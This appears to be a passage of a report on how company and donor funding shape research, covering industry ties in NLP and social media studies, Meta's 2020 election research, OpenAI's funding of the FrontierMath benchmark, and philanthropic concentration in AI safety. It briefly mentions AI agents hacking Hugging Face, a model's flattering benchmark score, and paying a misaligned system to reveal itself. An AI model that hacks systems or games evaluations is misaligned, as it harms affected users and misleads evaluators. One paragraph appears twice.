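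That ratio is fragile because the team's expected rate came from an estimate that 13.3 percent of NLP papers in 2022 had industry authors. Bosten and Kleinberg put the share at 36 percent for the same year, and in the team's own sample it was 44 percent. Using either figure as the baseline would remove much of the excess. The dependence on company models is still clear, because academics could rarely afford to train their own. But Aitken and colleagues say they have not proved capture. Proving it would require showing that, without the companies, researchers would have asked different questions or described their results differently. They suggest comparing periods or subfields with more and less industry involvement.

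Hagendorff and Meding searched company and academic papers for words such as "AI safety", "privacy", "security" and "ethic", and found a difference of only about 3 percentage points between the two groups. They conclude that academics have no obvious ethical superiority. Word counts are a crude measure, since a paper can mention security without criticizing anyone, but the result is some evidence that company researchers do not avoid these subjects altogether.

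### Undisclosed ties in social media research

The most careful recent study of undisclosed company ties concerns social media research rather than AI. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) searched 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Unlike the faculty survey, this study counted only ties within each journal's required disclosure period, three to five years, and the researchers checked every funding and employment tie by hand.

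The researchers found such a tie for 49 percent of the articles, but readers could identify one from the article itself in only 20 percent. Among the 227 articles whose authors had declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie. These figures are probably low. The researchers could compare public records with CVs for journal editors, and the records showed only 14 percent of the years in which an editor had company funding.

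Most authors had no company ties. A tenth of the authors, who tended to be the field's leading figures, accounted for 79 percent of the total years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had ties. About a third of the academic editors also had ties, as did about 30 percent of the few peer reviewers whose names were public. An independent researcher's paper may therefore be judged by people who work with the company it criticizes, a possible route of influence that the faculty survey missed.

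Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that about 80 percent of the articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a company tie. This figure is not a useful measure of pressure. They assume that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named, and they count a paper about Twitter as tied if an author had recently worked with someone at Microsoft. Counting such ties is sensible for disclosure, but many of them would give a company little influence over the paper.

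It assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named, and it counts a paper about Twitter as tied if an author had recently worked with someone at Microsoft. That rule is sensible for disclosure, but many of these ties would give a company little influence over the paper.

The researchers disclose some industry ties of their own. Jevin West was named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money, and Microsoft has funded his and Carl Bergstrom's research center. Joe Bak-Coleman has called on journals to audit the social media research they published and correct the record where authors broke the rules, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026).

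The most important finding is that company ties were more common in some topics than in others. The researchers sorted the articles into five groups according to the works they cited. Three groups, covering mental health, political behavior and social networks, had about the share of tied articles expected if ties were unrelated to topic. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. A company might well prefer research on sharing misinformation because it puts the attention on users rather than the product.

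Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether company money changed which topics researchers studied or went to people who already studied those topics. A third possibility is that researchers who distrust the platforms study their design and refuse their money. All three explanations would produce the same pattern in the data, and the first two would be forms of agenda-setting.

### Which lever the evidence supports

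The evidence is strongest for companies influencing what researchers study, although the best statistics come from social media research and show only a correlation. Those statistics are consistent with the Pymetrics audit, where the company chose the question, and with NLP researchers' dependence on models that companies decided to build.

Companies' use of researchers' reputations has clearer individual examples but has not been measured well. Pymetrics used an academic paper to sell its software, and Schmidt used one to persuade Congress. Both gained from a researcher's standing, whether or not the money had affected the research.

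There is much less evidence that company money biases findings in AI ethics. That is only slightly reassuring, because none of these studies compared the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers on the same question. The studies also didn't compare companies with other funders. Many of the same professors may have had defense grants, and nobody checked whether those grants had a similar effect on their choice of topics.

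### Technical safety research

Abdalla and Abdalla think company funding is more acceptable for technical problems than for ethics, and they propose keeping ethics research separate from ordinary computer science departments. The distinction is less clear in AI safety, where the answer to a technical question, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon, can delay a product. A researcher who takes the company's money to answer that question has much the same conflict of interest as an ethicist who takes money to write about the company's conduct.

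Technical work may be less biased. If a researcher reports that a safeguard stops an attack, someone else with access to the system can try the attack. A paper that defines fairness in a way that suits a company is harder to refute. Companies also need some safety research to succeed, because a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product. On problems like that, company money may speed up honest work.

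The concern about funders setting the agenda probably applies better to AI safety research. The Pymetrics audit is the closest parallel because it was a technical test of a company's product. The auditors may have measured everything correctly, but a safety evaluator who accepts a company's choice of tests could also measure everything correctly and still miss the main danger.

Dependence on companies for access to models may be a bigger problem in AI safety research than in the fields these studies cover. Many of the language models that academics used in 2022 were free to download, so the companies that made them couldn't take them back, but a researcher who studies a frontier company's unreleased model needs the company's continuing permission. The faculty survey can't show how much this matters because its data end in 2020, before Anthropic existed and chatbots made safety testing a regular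 part of releasing a product.

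## Meta's 2020 election studies and OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Counts of funding ties show which researchers a company could influence, but not what happens once the work begins. Two projects have unusually full records of what happened. Academics who took no money from Meta studied how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 American election, and the nonprofit Epoch AI used OpenAI's money to build FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models, though the public learned about the funding late. Both projects are relevant to AI safety research, though neither is a narrow example of it, because safety evaluators also study companies' products using data and systems that the companies control.

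### How the election project worked

Facebook, now Meta, announced the project in August 2020 (Facebook, 2020). Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose 15 more academics to join it (Tech Policy Press, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Meta paid for the research and its own researchers worked on it, but the outside academics took no pay.

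Meta and the academics agreed to register their hypotheses and study plans in advance, so that readers could check whether anyone had dropped an awkward result. They also promised to publish in open-access journals, ask users for explicit consent, and release data with identifying details removed. The academics had the final say over the design of each study, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the paper, whereas in the Pymetrics audit the company had set the criteria. An academic was always the lead author. Executives at Meta were not supposed to see the results of the first papers until a few weeks before publication.

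Facebook also invited Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to watch the project and comment on it publicly. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings and read emails, drafts and journal reviews. He described what he saw to Hendrix (2023) in the interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

### The feed experiment

In one experiment, researchers tested whether Facebook's ranking algorithm, which normally decides which posts a user sees first, makes Americans more polarized. For about three months around the election, they gave a randomly chosen group of consenting users a feed with the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual feed. If the algorithm were increasing polarization, the users with the chronological feed should have ended up less polarized than the control group.

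The new feed changed what people saw, including how much political and untrustworthy content, but had little effect on their attitudes or polarization. A related experiment removed reshared posts. According to Wagner's commentary, quoted in Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), this didn't reduce polarization either, and it left people knowing less about politics.

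*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) studied users who stopped using the platforms altogether. Their political participation fell, mainly online. Those who left Facebook knew less about general news but may also have believed less misinformation. So the project's results were mixed for Meta.

Wagner thinks the last months of a campaign are probably the hardest time to reduce polarization. He would have liked the experiments to start almost two years before the election, but the opportunity only came in spring 2020, and the teams had to rush to design the studies and get ethical approval.

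Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues raised a more serious objection in a 2024 letter to *Science*. They pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes reduced the misinformation that reached the control group, so readers of the original paper could conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects users from misinformation better than it does.

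Facebook had said publicly in November 2020 that it was taking temporary steps against election misinformation, so it would be unfair to call the changes secret. Facebook may have had a good reason for them, and they don't make the paper's measurements wrong for those three months. But Facebook could alter the product the academics were studying whenever it had a business or civic reason to, whereas a drug company can't change the pill halfway through a trial without telling the doctors.

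### Independence by permission

Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project should not be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission". Meta had described the same researchers as having "full operational and intellectual independence". Both descriptions are partly right. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views* reports that Wagner thought Meta mostly kept its promises, but he objected to how much depended on them.

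Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them analyze the raw data themselves. The academics on the 2020 election studies refused because they wanted no financial link to Meta, so they never got the raw data on individual users. They could check code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's staff ran an analysis. Refusing the money removed one way for Meta to influence the academics but made them more dependent on its staff for access.

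The academics also couldn't always tell what they were missing. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have done something with network data after all, and that another paper in the project was using a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. But he also saw them offer plenty of advice about methods, which the academics felt free to reject.

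Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It also ruled out experiments with new features that might reduce polarization or help people recognize false claims, so the academics could only test changes such as removing reshared posts or turning off the algorithm. A study of existing settings can help show whether Facebook causes harm, but it provides little evidence about whether a better-designed Facebook would cause less.

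The order of the papers is harder to judge. The project planned 17. Meta's researchers had told Wagner that they expected the experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those first. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* reports Wagner's view that Meta's business interests may have played a part. But the academics agreed to the order because experiments are quicker to analyze than studies that combine several kinds of data, and because leading journals like them. They could instead have started with a broad study of the information that circulates on Facebook. Its lead author was an assistant professor who needed it for tenure.

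The claim that Meta picked friendly academics is too simple to explain all this. Stroud and Tucker chose colleagues already connected to Social Science One, a group that arranges access to Facebook data, and Wagner concedes that one could call them pre-vetted. But he also says that some were longtime critics of the company.

### How Meta used the results

The academics had the most control over the text of the papers and the least over their publicity. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the first four studies added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta’s platforms alone cause harmful" polarization. Meta wanted to release his statement before the papers came out, but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly.

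Wagner and the journal *Science* both thought Clegg's claims went beyond the evidence. The word "alone" makes his statement easier to defend, since hardly any serious researcher thinks social media is the only cause of polarization. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* uses the episode as an example of how a company can gain from research it doesn't write. Meta benefited from the academics' reputations, which were more useful to it than those of paid consultants would have been because the academics had taken no money.

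The academics had expected something like this, so they hired their own public relations firm and refused to let Meta's press office into discussions about how to describe the findings. Few researchers could afford to hire a firm or to work for three years without pay from the project, which is another reason Wagner doesn't consider it a model.

### What OpenAI bought from Epoch AI

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems for measuring what AI models can do. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced it in *FrontierMath* on November 8, 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, which typically take an expert hours or days. A computer can check each answer, and a model has less than a 1 percent chance of guessing it. The best models at the time solved under 2 percent of the problems.

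A test like FrontierMath is useful only if the models haven't already seen the answers. Its announcement did not say that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could read most of them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the main terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the scores without asking OpenAI. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, and its permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

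That last clause gave OpenAI a narrow form of publication review. OpenAI could decide when readers learned that it had paid for the test, though it could not change a score.

### When people found out

Epoch AI asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement. It got permission only shortly before December 20, 2024, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported a score of about 25 percent on FrontierMath. Epoch AI then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but still didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

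In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who worked on FrontierMath had not known OpenAI was funding it. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

That explanation was incomplete. Epoch AI acknowledged soon afterwards that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It told only some of them, so OpenAI and Epoch AI shared responsibility for the silence.

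The apology also gave the impression that a held-out set already existed. But *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, by the economist Paul Romer, quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as writing at about the same time that the team was still developing one.

Late disclosure does harm even if every score is accurate. A mathematician willing to help a nonprofit measure AI might have refused to write problems for OpenAI, perhaps for fear of speeding up the technology, or might have asked for a higher fee. By January the problems were written and OpenAI owned them, so an apology couldn't restore that choice. For six weeks, readers also had no reason to treat FrontierMath differently from a test that no AI company had seen. When they learned about the funding, some stopped believing the o3 score, which hurt OpenAI too if the score was accurate.

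Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about company funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information unprompted. It has largely kept the promise to publish. The original announcement now has a conflict of interest statement, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI, which relies mostly on philanthropic grants, also lists its larger company contracts on its website.

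### Whether OpenAI's access changed the scores

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, but outsiders had no way to check this. A company can also benefit from a test without training on it, by trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. An OpenAI researcher later said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, which outsiders can't check either.

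Romer thought the planned set of 50 problems would be useless as a safeguard because OpenAI would see the questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them. He predicted that OpenAI would never allow an honest test of o3.

He was right about the weakness of withholding only solutions, but too pessimistic about the test. In April 2025 Epoch AI published its own result for o3, about 10 percent, against OpenAI's headline figure of 25 percent. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI's possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have given the model more computing power or better supporting software, and it had used an earlier set of 180 problems where Epoch AI used 290. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* notes that the model had changed, since OpenAI's December score came from a prerelease version. OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December that matched Epoch AI's.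 The 25 percent figure was flattering, but nobody has shown it to be false.

Epoch AI published a score that was awkward for OpenAI, its funder. OpenAI continued to work with Epoch AI, which lists two further OpenAI projects for 2026. This is fairly good evidence that Epoch AI was free to report its findings, at least about scores.

Epoch AI later found a better test for an unfair advantage. FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, has 20 problems that OpenAI has never received in any form, which answers Romer's objection. If OpenAI's models had benefited from its access, they should do worse on these 20. The table shows the results from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

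| Model and level | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Cheating would produce the opposite result, but the gap may only mean that the unseen problems are easier.

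Epoch AI chose the withheld solutions on Tiers 1–3 at random, which makes the comparison there fairer. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, a difference Epoch AI found was not statistically significant. But the smaller group had only 53 problems, and a rough 95 percent interval runs from 5 points lower to 25 points higher, so the data can't rule out a moderate advantage. The data also come from models released well after o3 and can't settle the original argument about December 2024.

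Any advantage OpenAI had from its access to the problems was gone by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 had the highest score. Its developer, Anthropic, is a competitor that did not have that access. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the model solved 87 percent of Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent of Tier 4.

### A number that was wrong

One published estimate of FrontierMath's error rate turned out to be far too low, though OpenAI's influence doesn't seem to be the reason. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from a second review of some problems that about 1 in 20 contained an error. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. After human checks, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42 percent of the original 350.

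Every model scored higher on the corrected version, and their ranking hardly changed. The errors had therefore lowered the scores of OpenAI's models along with everyone else's, which a funder trying to rig the test probably wouldn't have wanted. The more likely explanation is that very few people can check research-level mathematics, and the reviewers missed many errors. Epoch AI lists a FrontierMath data audit among its 2026 work with OpenAI, so OpenAI seems to have helped fix the flawed problems it paid for.

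Critics in 2025 focused on whether OpenAI had corrupted FrontierMath, which remains unproven, while a large but ordinary defect in the benchmark went uncorrected for over a year.

### Comparing the two

Nobody has shown that Meta or OpenAI caused a false number in either project. In both cases the company's influence lay elsewhere.

Meta influenced the research mainly by controlling access. It decided which data the academics could use and which experiments they could run, which gave it a good deal of power to set the agenda for people it wasn't paying. Preregistration couldn't prevent this, because researchers can only register a study that the company is willing to run. Wagner, the observer, couldn't prevent it either, although without him outsiders would probably never have heard about the network data.

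The clearest harm in the FrontierMath case came from OpenAI's control over disclosure. OpenAI's payment gave it the bargaining power to get that control written into the contract, but Epoch AI could have refused, or at least told every contributing mathematician that an AI company was paying. Besiroglu himself wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

The FrontierMath problem was therefore much easier to fix. A paragraph in the first email to contributors would have dealt with most of it, and withholding 20 math problems from OpenAI dealt with a good part of the rest. The academics in the Meta studies had already adopted almost every safeguard that a research team can adopt alone. To go further, they would have needed a right to the data without the company's consent. Wagner told Hendrix that he would like regulators to provide that right, along with legal protection for company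 researchers who share more than their employer wants. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give researchers some access to their data.

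## Coefficient Giving and the dependence of AI safety on a few donors

The academics who studied Facebook could refuse Meta's money because universities paid their salaries. Most AI safety nonprofits have no such income, and most of the charitable money in the field comes through one funder, Coefficient Giving.

### Who pays for Coefficient Giving

Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched Coefficient Giving in 2011. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its staff look for projects and recommend grants, but the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, supplies most of the money and can reject their recommendations. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organization has given away about $7 billion, much of it for global health and farm animals, and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

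In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Alexander Berger (2026) put Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 at more than $1 billion, of which more than $200 million, or about a fifth, came from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors' share of the AI safety grants is probably smaller, because the organization has raised a lot of its outside money for other causes. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the organization's statement that other donors had given more than $300 million for global health and wellbeing in the last few years.

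The forecasts for 2026 imply that Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety philanthropy will fall from about 70 percent to 55 or 60 percent, mainly because other donors' giving is growing even faster.

The grants can far exceed what a recipient spends in a year. In November 2025 Redwood Research received $36 million, about twelve times its spending in 2024. When a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI chose Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyze the breach. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy, since government institutes have had trouble keeping staff and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He was praising his own grants, but it is hard to name another funder that would have paid for Redwood on this scale.

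Coefficient Giving also pays for much of what surrounds the research. It has funded BlueDot Impact, whose online courses have trained more than 4,500 people; MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors; and Epoch AI, the maker of FrontierMath. It has also funded two of the tests that evaluators run on new models before release, one for hacking and one for biology, and it is the main funder of Transformer, which reports on the field. A researcher could learn the subject, find a mentor, get a job and read about her results in the press, all largely on one couple's money. Offending this funder may therefore put more than her next grant at risk.

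### Steering without contract clauses

Researchers who need money try to work out what funders like. In a field with many funders, a researcher whose idea doesn't appeal to the first three can try a fourth. In AI safety, a few grant officers can decide whether an idea gets funded, and for some years the largest funder had very few of them.

One critic guessed that Open Philanthropy had a single full-time grant officer for technical AI safety. Peter Favaloro, who makes these grants, didn't confirm the number, but he agreed that a staff shortage had held back technical grants for a year or two. The organization had found it hard to hire people with enough technical knowledge. He added that his colleagues had looked for opportunities they had missed and found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

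When one or two people judge most of a field, their taste works much like a research agenda, even if they never write one and turn people down for an innocent reason like a staff shortage. They also decide which projects count as excellent, so the shortage of good projects may partly reflect what they were looking for. Coefficient Giving has since admitted that it was slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety work more valuable. It said it was glad that another fund had been paying for some of this work in the meantime. Favaloro was already building a larger team when he answered the critic.

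Grant officers and grantees also know each other. Many live around Berkeley, California, where people in the field describe funders and grantees sharing offices, friends and parties, and sometimes dating. An applicant in London has fewer chances to explain an unusual idea to a grant officer informally. These ties don't prove favoritism. Ambitious researchers move to Berkeley because the field is there, and the funder has also backed groups far away, such as a research center at Georgetown University in Washington. Still, a researcher may hesitate to publish a harsh review of a project if the person who approved it is a friend who also funds her work.

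The head of a policy nonprofit has complained that the big AI safety funders judge most proposals on AI governance without written criteria. In an earlier job he ran grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges awarded points for stated results and everyone could see the scores. In AI safety he never learned what his donors expected to get for their money. Points would suit this field less well, because nobody can count disasters that were prevented. But a researcher rejected without reasons can't tell whether the funder disliked her method, topic or conclusion, so she may change all three.

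### The collapse of FTX

In 2022 researchers briefly had a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, financed the Future Fund, a charity that promised grants to many nonprofits in the field. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Nonprofits lost promised grants they had counted on, according to Transformer. Some that had already received their money had to give it back, because the people winding up FTX were trying to recover what they could for its creditors. Having to return a grant is much harsher than losing a renewal. Suppose a small laboratory has spent $600,000 of a $1 million grant on salaries when the donor goes bankrupt. If it then has to return the full amount, it owes $1 million but has only $400,000 in the bank, though nobody has complained about its work.

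Bankman-Fried's failure differs from the other cases because it could harm researchers' independence even if he wanted nothing from them, since a laboratory that can't pay its staff can't choose its own research questions. A donor's legal and financial health can therefore matter as much as his opinions, and few grantees can check it.

The collapse also left Moskovitz, the remaining large donor, more dominant. He later wrote that the field had seemed to be gaining the variety of donors he wanted, but no longer did after FTX was gone. Having a second donor hadn't protected his reputation either, since he said outsiders saw him as just another adherent of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

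### The 2024 cuts

In 2024 Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it would leave several smaller areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants, and by default wouldn't enter new ones in the near term. Berger apologized to the grantees and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

Neither organization published a full list of the cuts at the time. People who knew about them mentioned the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Two other areas were closer to AI safety. One was research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it, but Good Ventures would not fund it. The other was projects run by the rationalist community, a movement devoted to clearer reasoning in which many early worries about AI developed.

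Moskovitz explained the decision in a long public exchange with critics, including Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong. Habryka guessed that the couple wanted to avoid work that could damage their reputation, or that was weird enough to cause them other problems. Moskovitz at first called this basically right, and said that such work caused problems for the wider movement too. Research on digital minds, for example, might lead people to think that fears about AI depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films.

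He later withdrew his agreement because readers thought he meant only public relations. He said he was also short of energy, attention and political influence, and that these were more limited than money. He hoped other donors would fund the areas he was leaving, including digital minds, so he wasn't trying to stop the research.

Moskovitz had some grounds for thinking that people blame a donor for whatever happens after a grant. Many people in San Francisco associated him with Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, although he hadn't voted for Boudin. In 2019 he had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that supported Boudin in later years, and a public statement clarifying this did little to change people's minds. Whereas Meta had used academics' good reputations to improve its own, Moskovitz worried that grantees would bring him blame, which he could avoid by not funding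 them.

When critics asked for details of specific decisions, he declined because he expected people to use each explanation against him. "So I'll choose to be less legible instead," he wrote. His reluctance is understandable, but if researchers don't know where the boundary lies, the cautious ones will keep well away from it, and he will discourage more work than he intended.

Something like this seems to have happened at Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz, relying on Habryka's impression of how people there felt, accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said this hadn't been his aim and that he would try to reduce it. The effect matters because grant officers recommend projects to the donor, who can't approve awkward ones if they stop suggesting them.

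The cuts did not threaten most technical researchers' income, though. The organization's spending on technical safety, security and fieldbuilding more than doubled the next year. Mild dissent did not rule out funding either. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, argued in the same discussion that people should study AI systems' preferences, because this might make it possible to pay a misaligned system to reveal itself. He called this closely connected to the work on digital minds that Good Ventures had just declined to fund. Redwood still received its $36 million the following year.

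### Habryka's objections

Habryka thought the cuts removed the most original part of the field. He believed a willingness to follow strange arguments had attracted the researchers and several of the other donors, including Jaan Tallinn. He argued that a funder that avoids strange topics today would miss the next field like AI safety. He described the new policy as closer to a blacklist than a change of priorities, because it seemed to exclude a whole community rather than particular projects.

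Moskovitz replied that he couldn't know everyone in the community, and that he had disagreed with the results of past grants too often to trust people by default. He also said that he didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgment. Since he is the main donor, this means a researcher can persuade the professional staff and still be turned down by someone with far less time to read her proposal. The money is his, though, and he was unusually candid about how he spends it.

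Habryka's most serious charge was that Open Philanthropy had discouraged competition. He had worked on two programs to help other donors give, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. He said the funder had refused to pay for them, had advised him several times against working on them, and had later stopped funding everything at Lightcone except LessWrong. He stopped most of his work on Lightspeed partly as a result.

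Another participant answered that Tallinn was already backing these programs, so it made sense to let him pay for them. Habryka granted that this wasn't a crazy position. His organization had also lost money, and he called the funder's whole portfolio bad for the world, which few others in the discussion seemed to accept. But Moskovitz didn't dispute the point about competition. He said he was sorry if his staff had dissuaded Habryka from finding new donors, and took much of the responsibility for the lost time and energy.

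Someone also suggested that Good Ventures give a large lump sum to an independent grantmaker and give up control of it. Such an endowment would protect researchers better than any promise of tolerance, because the donor couldn't take the money back after a finding he disliked. Moskovitz said he had once proposed this himself, but his team had told him that critics would hold him responsible for the grants anyway, and he now thought his team was right. He said he might return to the idea in some years if real variety among donors proved impossible.

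### Telling grantees to find other donors

Coefficient Giving mainly responds to complaints about its dominance by saying that it wants more funders to support AI safety. In 2025 it conceded that it and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and asked others to correct its blind spots. It occasionally offers to match what grantees raise elsewhere.

It also described how grantees create a kind of match for themselves when they cap the share of their funding that comes from one source. Suppose a laboratory needs $10 million a year, wants no more than half its funding from Good Ventures, and has raised $3 million from others. It can accept only $3 million from Good Ventures, for a total of $6 million. Each extra dollar from another donor lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. If the cap is a quarter, each outside dollar lets it accept only about 33 cents.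 So a laboratory that insists on independence may have to stay small until it finds other donors, while a less careful one can grow at once.

According to Coefficient Giving, other donors can currently find opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. One reason is that Good Ventures declines to fund some promising work, such as that of certain conservative policy groups. Coefficient Giving made this estimate in an appeal for donors, so the exact numbers deserve some suspicion. But the appeal is a sign of good faith, since a funder that wanted to control the field would be unlikely to advertise the projects it had passed over.

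New donors may still rely on the same advisers. Coefficient Giving has a team that recommends grants to more than 20 people who give significant amounts to AI safety. If they follow its recommendations, a grantee will have many donors but will still have had to convince the same few staff. Habryka raised a related worry in 2024. He thought a new donor with more than about $200 million should set up a separate organization, because staff at the existing one would keep Moskovitz's reputation in mind even when spending someone else's money. Moskovitz answered that he wanted Good Ventures to become one important donor among several. Coefficient Giving has praised two rival advisers, Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, for working independently of it.

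### The couple's stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz and Tuna were also among Anthropic's earliest investors. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report on the investment. Moskovitz had served as a non-voting board observer. In early 2025 the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. The stake would be worth billions of dollars today. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit.

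This account comes from the spokesman, not from a tax or securities filing. It does not specify how large the stake is, who controls the nonprofit, whether the nonprofit has sold any shares, or what it spends money on. A future tax return might provide some of this information.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her accusation is an inference, but personal ties make it easier to believe. Transformer points out that Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, led the latest revision of its main safety policy and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

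These ties show that people at the funder and the company know each other well, but they don't show why Coefficient Giving refused a grant. It may think that campaigns for a pause won't work, or that they would make its other grantees look extreme. It also turned down many proposals that had nothing to do with Anthropic. An internal message linking a refusal to Anthropic's interests would support Elmore's reading, but none has become public. Berger told Smith that his organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI chose Redwood to examine its breach, which suggests that it doesn't regard every Coefficient Giving grantee as an agent of Anthropic.

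Moving the shares to a nonprofit was an improvement because it removed the couple's personal gain, but the nonprofit can still give away more when Anthropic is worth more. This could affect AI safety budgets even if the nonprofit spends everything on malaria, because the couple could then shift some of their Facebook money from malaria to AI safety. Nobody outside their circle can tell how large this effect is, and naming the nonprofit would be an easy first step toward finding out.

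### Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff

People at Anthropic may soon have far more to give than Moskovitz and Tuna. The company's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), the seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

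Employees can add to this, and Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic matches their gifts of shares with up to three times as much of its own stock. At the top rate, an employee who gives $1 million in shares sends $4 million to charity, $3 million of it from the company. A safety nonprofit that refuses company money but accepts gifts from company staff would have to decide which of these the matching stock is. The sums matter to shareholders too, and Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic told prospective investors about a large non-cash expense connected with charity.

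Employees and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares in early 2026, so a few may have begun giving. But many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable. Berger said he had basically no idea how much would come to Coefficient Giving, because the donors are many separate individuals.

Not all giving from AI wealth will go to AI safety. Donors may prefer global health, animal welfare or political campaigns, and one founder plans to give to a children's savings program. But even a small share would greatly increase the field's funding. Ransohoff's estimate implies about $37 billion a year in giving from AI wealth across all causes. Five percent of that would be about $1.85 billion, slightly more than the field is expected to receive from all charitable donors in 2026.

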